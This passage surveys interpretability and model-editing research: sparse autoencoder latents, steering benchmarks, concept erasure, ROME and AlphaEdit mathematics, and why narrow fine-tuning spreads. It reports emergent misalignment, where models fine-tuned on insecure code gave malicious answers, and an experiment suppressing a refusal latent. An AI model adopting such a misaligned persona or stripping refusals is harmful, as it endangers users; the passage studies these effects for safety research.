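Other features are split only because splitting lowers the loss. Makelov and colleagues (2025) constructed data with only two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best one with two. In GPT-2 Small, they found information about a name's position spread over at least ten latents, so anyone looking for the "position" feature would have to find all of them. Each latent responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

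Narrow SAEs may instead merge features that often occur together. Even the latents of a wide SAE aren't necessarily basic units. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, it broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Retraining an SAE from a different random start may also give different latents. In one test with two SAEs of 3,072 latents, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so a match can be loose. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually, but as a group they occupy much the same subspace in each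 run. The SAEs may therefore represent the same information along different axes.

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to SAEs of different widths for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the formula holds for even wider SAEs, the share never falls below 18.6%. The missing part can matter for behaviour. Leaving out the reconstruction errors in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits that Marks and colleagues (2025) built out of latents.

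Variance is also an imperfect measure of how much a direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction with high variance. Changing that direction had almost no effect on the model's output, except at the first token. A second SAE, trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as later activations, used only two latents for the same cluster.

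### How well do nearly random dictionaries score?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores show that an SAE has learned the right directions. They trained control SAEs whose directions started out random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. In stricter controls, either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights stayed completely fixed. Their summary of the comparison gives these scores:

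| Test | Trained SAEs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test uses a trained mask to select which latents to copy from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edited model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

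These results cast doubt on the tests, but the controls could learn somewhat more than "nearly random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 channels typically overlap by only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. With fully fixed random directions, one SAE design scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with about 0.73 for its trained version. But in one setting, fixed random directions still detected concepts as well as trained ones did. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

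They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 channels, with an average of 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

This test is very hard because the growth term for sparse optimisation, k log(d/k), is already about 100, as large as the number of channels. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the task is possible under some conditions. In that case, the other designs recovered almost none of the features but still explained about two-thirds of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a design has recovered the features.

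Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from controls. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to reconstruct the positions of the pieces on the board from a model trained on chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.85, while SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored 0.01. So the SAEs had captured something the chess model had learned, although ordinary probes did better, scoring 0.98.

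### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the best demonstrations of editing with latents. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart from a language model's activations. In the training texts, gender and profession always went together, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. They then did the following:

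1. They found a circuit of latents that affected the classifier's output, with 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
2. A person examined each latent and decided whether it was relevant to the profession.
3. They ablated the irrelevant ones, mostly related to gender, which left 12 latents in Pythia's circuit and three in Gemma's.
4. They tested the classifier on texts in which gender and profession varied independently.

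The table shows the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst, as reported by Shi and colleagues.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| same number of random latents removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| chosen latents removed | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| chosen latents removed, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

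The random control shows that removing just any 55 latents does not help. It is a weak test, though, because most latents are inactive on any given text and removing them changes little. The 50.0% for Gemma is a large improvement but no better than chance. After retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, so the edited activations still contained the information about professions.

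The latents were useful here because gender and profession couldn't be separated in the training texts, so any direction fitted to gender on those texts would have captured profession too. The SAEs were trained on general text, where the two vary more independently. Marks and colleagues still needed a person who knew which cue was unwanted, and they didn't compare their edit with a gender direction fitted on other labelled texts. Another method, which built a new classifier from 20 hand-chosen keywords, scored lower than the first edit on Pythia (67.7%) but much higher on Gemma (86.7%).

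### How well do latents steer a model?

*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to make its output more about baseball, for example. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean:

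score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by forcing baseball into every sentence until the text is incoherent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| one direction trained for each concept (rank-one fine-tuning) | 0.543 |
| average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.239 |
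| SAE latent | 0.165 |

The difference of averages beat the SAE latent on 58.7% of concepts, and the trained direction beat it on 81.8%, counting ties as half. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, can do much better still. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), separate LoRAs for each of the 500 concepts averaged 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B. That is close to prompting's score in the original benchmark, though the setups differ.

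AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels of SAE latents. A label based on the texts that activate a latent doesn't necessarily describe what the latent does to the output, so this choice didn't necessarily give SAEs an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, removed those that scored poorly on a measure of influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

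With these choices, steering with latents came close to AxBench's LoRA result, though it remained below prompting. So the poor result in 2025 was at least partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose and labelled the latents. But the new method keeps only the 50 best matches, so it can skip any concept without a good latent, while AxBench fixes its concepts in advance. It also needs labelled texts, so it gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs.

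*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual method, choosing the highest-ranked latents, often doesn't give the best steering. Some random subsets of the top candidates steered better.

Anthropic also tested how well descriptions of latents predict their effects, using latents from a related method that approximates a model's MLPs. A language model ranked three to five similar latents by how likely each was to steer a prompt in a certain way. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, the latent that had the effect got an average rank of 0.457 when the language model was given only the texts that activated each latent. Adding the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to improved this to 0.355. The test used only ten groups of latents, but it suggests that a convincing description is a poor guide to which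 latent to edit.

### Does erasing a concept damage anything else?

A useful edit must also leave other behaviour unchanged. The clearest examples of failure come from image models. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tested several ways to stop an image generator from drawing objects such as horses. Some existing methods find the latents that respond to horses and multiply their strengths by a negative number. Weaker interventions often left part of the horse in the picture.

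These latents are never negative in normal use, so a large negative multiplier can push the activations far outside their usual range. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, between 44.7% and 100% of the activations had an unusual length after a typical multiplier was applied, depending on the SAE. Between 43.1% and 61% of the edited images had visible defects, compared with 1% to 2% of images from the unedited generators.

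Cassano and colleagues then used the same latents only for locating the horse. Wherever a horse latent was more active than average, they replaced the activations with those from another part of the same image. For one method, this reduced the share of images with defects from 57% to 16.3%. The latents were therefore good enough for locating the horse, and most of the damage came from using their directions to edit it.

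Language models provide similar evidence. Cassano and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who edited latents to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. The model became safer on the intended tests but did worse on unrelated benchmarks, whichever latents they edited.

A November 2025 report from Anthropic is more encouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy on them fell to 48.1% when the prompts expressed a harmful intent. Suppressing a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. One latent can therefore have a large effect, but Anthropic didn't measure side effects broadly, so the result doesn't show whether the edit is selective.

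Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a model of medical recordings. They changed more and more latents and measured how quickly the target concept disappeared compared with other concepts. They subtracted the result for random latents, so general damage to the model wouldn't count as success. They could change some concepts separately, but age and disease were so closely linked that they couldn't suppress either without the other.

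Even a clean edit of this kind is a weak form of unlearning, because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with access to the weights can run the model without the edit. For image models, *PEAK* (2026) proposes using latents to guide a change to the weights, reducing the response to the unwanted concept while keeping the other latents' responses close to the original.

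### When are latents better than labelled examples?

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish starting with parts of a network and asking what they do from starting with a concept and looking for the parts that represent it. SAEs are designed for the first task, but most of the tests where they do worse than other methods are versions of the second.

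For known concepts, supervised methods clearly do better than latents. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on latents in four conditions where latents might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. These probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but worse on average in all four conditions.

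*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found the same in a model that predicts protein structures. An ordinary probe for strands, one of the basic shapes in a protein, had an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. A probe that used all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probes' performance in one part of the model. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information but spread it over several latents.

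In a companion study, the same researchers also found latents for functional patterns in proteins that were missing from a standard database, including one at the active site of certain enzymes. No one could have trained a probe for these patterns from that database's labels. Similarly, when Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, researchers found latents that seemed to respond to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. They chose these examples by hand and didn't measure how reliably the latents detect them, but each latent is a candidate that people can test.

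Latents can also help check an edit made by another method. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) trains SAEs on an image model before a concept is erased, then compares the latents' responses before and after the erasure. This can reveal traces of the concept that ordinary prompts miss, but because of absorption, an inactive latent doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

For most editing tasks, it therefore makes sense to use latents to find a candidate property, then collect labelled examples and train a direction for it. Editing the latents themselves can be worth doing when, as in SHIFT, the available examples can't separate the unwanted cue from the task but a person can recognise the cue among a few dozen latents.

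## Why does changing one behaviour in the weights change others?

Changing a weight matrix to edit one fact affects every input that uses the same channels. The effect on another fact depends on the size of the change and on how much the two facts' activations overlap in that layer. One edit usually does little harm elsewhere, but the effects of many edits can add up. Further training has similar side effects and usually includes no step to limit them.

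### How does ROME rewrite a fact?

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The *key* k is the neuron activations at the last token of a subject, such as "The Space Needle". Each column of W is one neuron's fixed vector. The *value* v = Wk is the sum of these vectors weighted by the activations, and the MLP adds it to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600.

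To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that the Space Needle's key kₑ produces this value. Many changes to W would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write out the full derivation, which amounts to the following:

1. Let δ = v* − Wkₑ be the required change in the value. The change in the matrix, Δ, must satisfy Δkₑ = δ.
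2. Collect a large sample of other keys as the columns of a matrix K. The edit changes their values by ΔK, so the total squared disturbance is ‖ΔK‖².
3. This total depends on the sample only through C = KKᵀ, a table of how active each channel is and which channels are active together.
4. Minimising the disturbance while keeping Δkₑ = δ gives

Δ = δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the edit is *rank-one*. It responds to a single combination of channels and changes the output along a single direction. Hu and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

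### How does the edit reach other facts?

Multiplying Δ by the key kⱼ of another fact gives the side effect on that fact:

Δkⱼ = pδ, where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

The other fact's value moves in the same direction as the edited one, by a fraction p of the distance. Multiplying by C⁻¹ *whitens* the keys, rescaling them so that all directions have the same average activity. So p measures how much the two keys overlap after whitening.

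A two-channel example shows what whitening does. Suppose the edited fact has the key (1,1) and two other facts have the keys (1,0) and (0,1). Without whitening, each of the other two facts receives half of the edit. Suppose also that the channels are uncorrelated and the first is more active, with a total squared activity of 4 in the sample against 1 for the second. With whitening, the fact with key (1,0) receives 0.2 of the edit and the fact with key (0,1) receives 0.8. The whitening in ROME therefore moves most of the edit to the less active channel, which helps on average but harms the few facts that rely on that channel.

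Small disturbances to an unrelated fact can add up over many edits. Suppose all whitened keys have the same length, every edit changes its value by a vector of length 1, and each edit overlaps with the unrelated fact by 0.03. If the signs are random, 1,000 edits disturb that fact by about 0.03 × √1,000 = 0.95, nearly as much as editing it directly. If all the disturbances point the same way, the total is 30.

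A disturbance of 0.95 does not necessarily change the answer, because the sum of many unrelated edits points in a roughly random direction, not towards one particular wrong answer as a deliberate edit does. With 1,600 channels, a random vector of that length typically has a component of only about 0.02 along any given direction.

Edits also disturb one another. If we edit 1,000 facts one after another, the first is exposed to 999 later edits and the last to none, so we expect the model to lose its oldest edits first.

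### Do overlapping keys explain why repeated editing fails?

ROME and a related method, MEMIT, severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits, according to earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite. They argue that superposition is the fundamental reason, because the side effects would vanish if all whitened keys were at right angles to one another.

To test this, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts that 11 language models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families could all complete correctly. They recorded each fact's key in every layer and calculated p for all pairs. Every layer of every model had overlaps. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large. The distribution was more sharply peaked in larger models, which they read as weaker superposition.

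In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap p was largest, at 1.00, for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that such facts are closely related, and that editing Mayakovsky's native language in this layer would change Bukovsky's too.

There is probably a simpler explanation for the seven pairs that had an overlap of 1.00 in this layer. In each pair, the two subjects end in the same letters or digits. The key is computed at the subject's last token, and GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention block, so that MLP receives information about that token alone. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical keys there, whatever facts the model has stored about them. The highest overlap among the other pairs was 0.13. People normally edit GPT-J in later layers, where the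 key also depends on the rest of the name.

These few pairs also affect the main statistic, kurtosis, which Hu and colleagues use to measure how peaked the distribution is. Kurtosis depends heavily on extreme values. The 128 facts give 16,256 overlaps, counting each pair in both directions. If 14 of them are 1 and the rest have a typical size of 0.01, the kurtosis is about 930. With a typical size of 0.03, it is about 280. Without the 14 extreme values, it would be 3 in both cases if the rest follow a bell curve. We can therefore learn little from the kurtosis about the size of an ordinary overlap.

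The peak near zero is also weak evidence that models learn to keep facts apart, because whitening alone produces such a peak. For two unrelated keys from text like that used to compute C, p is typically about 1/√m in a layer with m neurons. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons per layer, so this is 1/128, or about 0.008. With overlaps of this size, 1,000 edits with random signs would change an unrelated fact by only about a quarter as much as one edit changes its target. If models fail after dozens or hundreds of edits, something else must contribute, such as a minority of large overlaps, some unusually large edits, or edits that push many values in the same direction.

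Keys can overlap even without superposition, when each feature has its own channel. Suppose a layer has one channel each for "Russian", "poet" and "dissident", so Mayakovsky's key is (1,1,0) and Bukovsky's is (1,0,1). Without whitening, half of an edit to one man also applies to the other, because both are Russian. An edit that depended only on "poet" would avoid this, but ROME selects channels by their average activity, not their relevance to the fact.

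Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell until those facts were lost, which confirms that the damage accumulates. To test their explanation directly, one could check whether the facts with the largest overlaps are lost first, or change the overlaps while keeping the edits the same size.

### Can edits avoid the facts they should preserve?

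MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once by solving a single least-squares problem for all the new keys and values. It also spreads the change over several layers. Like ROME, it doesn't force the effect on any particular old fact to be zero.

AlphaEdit, a method by Fang and colleagues, does impose this condition. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, describe how it works. Let K₀ hold the keys of the facts to be preserved. AlphaEdit finds the directions along which these keys have practically no activity, called the *null space*, and builds a matrix P that removes everything else from a key. Since PK₀ = 0, any edit of the form ΔP leaves the preserved values unchanged:

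(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The first term makes the new keys K₁ produce the new values V₁. The second discourages changes to facts edited earlier, whose keys are in Kₚ, and the third keeps the edit small.

Restricting edits to fewer directions protects old facts but can make new facts harder to edit separately. Suppose a layer has three channels and the preserved facts use only channels 1 and 2, so edits may act only through channel 3. Two new facts have the keys (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Without whitening or projection, an edit to the first would reach the second at 0.64 of its strength. With the projection, both keys become (0, 0, 0.8), so the second fact receives the whole edit, and the layer can't give the two facts different new values.

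The null space also has a fixed size. If a layer has 14,336 neurons and the preserved keys take up 10,000 directions, 4,336 directions remain. AlphaEdit can then make at most 4,336 exact edits with arbitrary new values in that layer.

Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan extended this to 10,000. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of edits for which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. The second is the percentage of closely related facts it still gets right. All figures are from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits.

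| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |

After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B gave nearly all the new answers, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but its accuracy on related facts had already dropped by about 20 percentage points. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the sampled keys in K₀, because a related fact outside the sample can have a key close to the edited one. On a second benchmark, ZsRE, accuracy on neighbouring questions hardly changed.

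At 5,000 edits, the models preferred the new answer about half the time, which is no better than choosing at random between the two answers the score compares. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's later recovery to 97.8%, because the next 5,000 edits would have to repair the first 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The earlier collapse could also be a fault in the evaluation.

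General abilities declined more gradually and by different amounts. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J was much more stable, though it started with low scores on some of these tests.

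Probability scores can also miss serious damage. Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when nearly all the new answers were in place. A bug in the text-generation code caused part of the problem, but fixing it helped only the unedited models. They couldn't tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the editing or from another bug.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but not on Gemma-2-2B, where the edited model preferred the new answer in only 45% of cases. The method assumes that what an MLP adds to the residual stream changes in proportion to the weights. This doesn't hold in Gemma-2, which rescales each MLP's output before adding it. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but we can conclude little from that, because the unedited model already assigned about the same probability to right and wrong answers in this test.

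### Is there a limit of about 13 edits?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May 2026, claims that superposition limits every editing method to a number of edits proportional to the square root of the model's width. The formula is

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)).

Here d is the width of the residual stream, τ the largest disturbance a feature can tolerate, and η the average size of an edit. The constant c describes how much feature directions overlap, and α is the number of features divided by d. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, τ = 0.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and α = 2.1, which gives a limit of about 13 edits.

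An edit must disturb something when features outnumber dimensions and their keys have no special arrangement, but the formula for the limit doesn't follow from its assumptions. The derivation treats edits as independent, with the variance of the disturbance growing in proportion to K/d, where K is the number of edits. The typical disturbance then grows as √(K/d), so the number of edits that reaches a fixed tolerance is proportional to d, not √d. With Guo's values, the limit becomes about 85 edits. The limit would be proportional to √d if all the disturbances added up in the same direction. That worst case gives a number of edits that is certainly safe, but more may be possible.

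The formula also uses the wrong width for ROME and MEMIT. Their keys are lists of neuron activations, and a layer of Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons. Guo's ratio of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features. That many directions could all be at right angles in 11,008 channels, and then the argument for an unavoidable side effect would not apply. A real layer may well have more features, but then the ratio needs a new estimate.

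Hu and colleagues found that many overlaps between real keys are near zero and a few are very large, unlike the small, uniform overlaps that Guo assumes. The damage should therefore depend strongly on which facts someone edits.

Guo's experiments give the formula some support. Guo edited Llama-2 7B with ROME and found that it retained 99% of 5,000 trivia facts after one edit, 91% after ten, 84% after 15 and 58% after 50. Guo chose the tolerance τ to match the point at which retention visibly declines, so the agreement for this model is partly built in. But the experiments also compared models of different widths. The observed limits were about 5 edits for GPT-2 Small, 6 for GPT-2 Medium, 9 for Pythia-1.4B and 13 for Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 7B is 5.3 times as wide as GPT-2 Small, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high, which is closer to a square root than to direct proportion. The models also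 differ in depth and training, and the estimates have margins of one or two edits.

The results for MEMIT are less favourable. Guo predicts a limit of about 38 edits when MEMIT changes three layers, and reports that retention stayed above 90% until about 25 edits. But the table in the thesis shows that retention was already down to 90% at 15 edits and was 84% at 25.

AlphaEdit's results also make a general limit of this size implausible. With the same constants, the formula allows about eight edits per layer in GPT-2 XL. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, that model still preferred nearly all the new answers and got 66% of related facts right, down from 78%. The two studies measure damage differently, but the gap is very large. The evidence supports a practical limit for particular methods and models, but not a universal limit set by width.

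### Why does narrow fine-tuning spread?

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't whiten keys or protect old ones. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output. One step of gradient descent with step size η, on an input with key k, changes the matrix by −ηgkᵀ. The output for another input with key kⱼ then changes by

−η(k·kⱼ)g.

This has the same form as the side effect of an edit, but with a plain inner product instead of a whitened one. A channel that is active on most inputs therefore carries the change to most inputs. With ReLU neurons, the inner product can't be negative, so a single step never moves the outputs for two inputs in opposite directions.

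In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under several other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such narrow training. Several latents for "misaligned personas" had changed. A latent for a toxic persona controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a model would behave that way. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, so the narrow training had apparently not erased the model's ordinary behaviour.

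*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) gives further evidence for a shared direction. Steering against a single latent in Gemma 2 9B reduced the rate of misaligned answers in three models, each fine-tuned in a different domain: from 27.5% to 5.0% for medicine, from 16.7% to 3.3% for law, and from 18.8% to 6.7% for security. These are the best results from several runs. A language model had labelled the latent "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric", so few people would have picked it out by its name.

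One possible reason training on code would strengthen a toxic persona is that the direction for "insecure code" overlaps with the one for "malicious character". Strengthening the first would then also strengthen the second.

But the behaviour can spread even when no directions overlap, because the training data may not distinguish a narrow rule from a general one. If every example contains insecure code, "cause harm when writing code" and "cause harm" both fit the data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn the narrow rule if training includes a penalty on changes to its predictions. But the general rule reached a lower loss, withstood disturbances better, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining. These advantages may be why training favours the general rule.

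The two explanations suggest different remedies. If overlap is responsible, removing the training examples closest to the harmful direction should help. If the general rule is easier to learn, the model could still learn it from the remaining examples, and a penalty or contrasting examples would be more reliable. Both causes may contribute.

### Does overlap cause forgetting?

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an earlier ability when a network learns a new task. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe three ways in which this can happen to a single feature:

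- *Overlap*: the feature's direction turns towards another feature's direction, and interference increases.
- *Fading*: the direction gets shorter, so the feature has a weaker effect on the activations.
- *Misaligned readout*: the direction changes, but later layers still read along the old one.

Fading matters more when features already overlap. Suppose two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart. Each has a feature capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the second's rises to 0.94. If they had been at right angles, both capacities would have stayed at 1.

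A misaligned readout is easier to repair, because the information is still there. If a direction turns by 60 degrees and the readout stays fixed, the reading drops from 1 to 0.5. Turning the readout by the same angle restores the reading, provided the new direction doesn't overlap with others.

Masip and colleagues worked out when each problem should arise in a small linear model with known features. If a second task never activates the first task's features, their directions receive no gradient, so they stay the same except that weight decay can shrink them. The problems come from features that are active in both tasks but no longer help with the second, or make its answers worse. Training on the second task changes these features' directions regardless of the effect on the first.

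In experiments where networks learned five tasks in a row, they forgot much more when the tasks activated the same features than when they activated separate ones. Reading out more quantities per task made this worse, because each readout pulls on the shared features in its own direction. Adding layers also made it worse, even without nonlinear functions between them. In deeper networks, some forgetting occurred even when the tasks had separate features, probably because features that are separate in the data still pass through the same weights.

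Masip and colleagues then trained a small vision transformer on pairs of image classes, one pair after another, with a separate output layer for each pair. They followed the features with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several versions of a model. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell. The features changed in length, but the overlap between important features stayed largely stable. Rebuilding the readout from the new directions restored accuracy for the first pair but hardly helped with the others, so fading, the loss of length, seemed to matter most. Overlap was higher when the model had to distinguish all the classes together in a second version of the experiment. The crosscoder only estimates the features, and Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary.

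Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied overlap between features in networks trained on artificial data with known features. Each task had its own features, and training regularly repeated some old examples. The layer they examined had fewer dimensions than each task had features. Throughout training, they measured the length of each feature's direction and how much it overlapped with the others, then fitted an equation for how the length changes.

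Features with short directions and high overlap faded fastest. Features with long directions were fairly stable even when they overlapped strongly with others. Making features sparser increased overlap, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but also tended to make directions longer, so more overlap didn't necessarily mean more forgetting.

The exact equation is uncertain because the fitted terms varied between runs, although the main pattern held. Wasilewski and colleagues also defined forgetting as a direction getting shorter and didn't relate this closely to accuracy, which also depends on whether the readout still matches the direction. Still, in both studies, overlap alone was a poor predictor of what a network will forget.

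### Can training put knowledge where it is easy to remove?

If side effects come from shared weights, one solution is to stop certain knowledge from spreading through them in the first place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes deciding during training which data can change which part of a network. For example, a developer who wants to be able to remove knowledge about dangerous viruses could reserve 100 neurons for it:

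1. The model processes every text normally, using all its neurons.
2. When it computes the weight updates for a text about viruses, a mask multiplies the gradients by 1 for the reserved neurons and by 0 elsewhere. Other texts have their own masks.
3. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons.

The masks can differ between documents or even tokens, and their values can be anything from 0 to 1. The masks affect only the gradients, so the model's predictions on a given text stay the same until the weights change.

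Unlike a separate small model trained on viruses, the reserved neurons can build on everything the rest of the network computes. But other parts of the network also receive the reserved neurons' outputs during training and may come to rely on them for harmless tasks, so deleting these neurons could make the model worse at those tasks. Some knowledge of viruses could also survive the deletion if some texts about viruses lack the right label, since these texts update the ordinary weights. A developer would have to test for both problems after deleting the neurons.

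The LACUNA testbed described earlier similarly confined personal details to known weights, which let a simple unlearning method remove nearly all the targeted email addresses without harming the others. But each group of people needed its own 5% of the weights, so a network has room for at most 20 groups.

Reserving weights therefore gives up part of the advantage of a shared encoding. It also requires developers to decide before or during training what they may later want to remove. It is most practical for a few kinds of knowledge that are clearly dangerous and easy to label, and much less so for the thousands of separate facts that ROME and AlphaEdit are meant to change.
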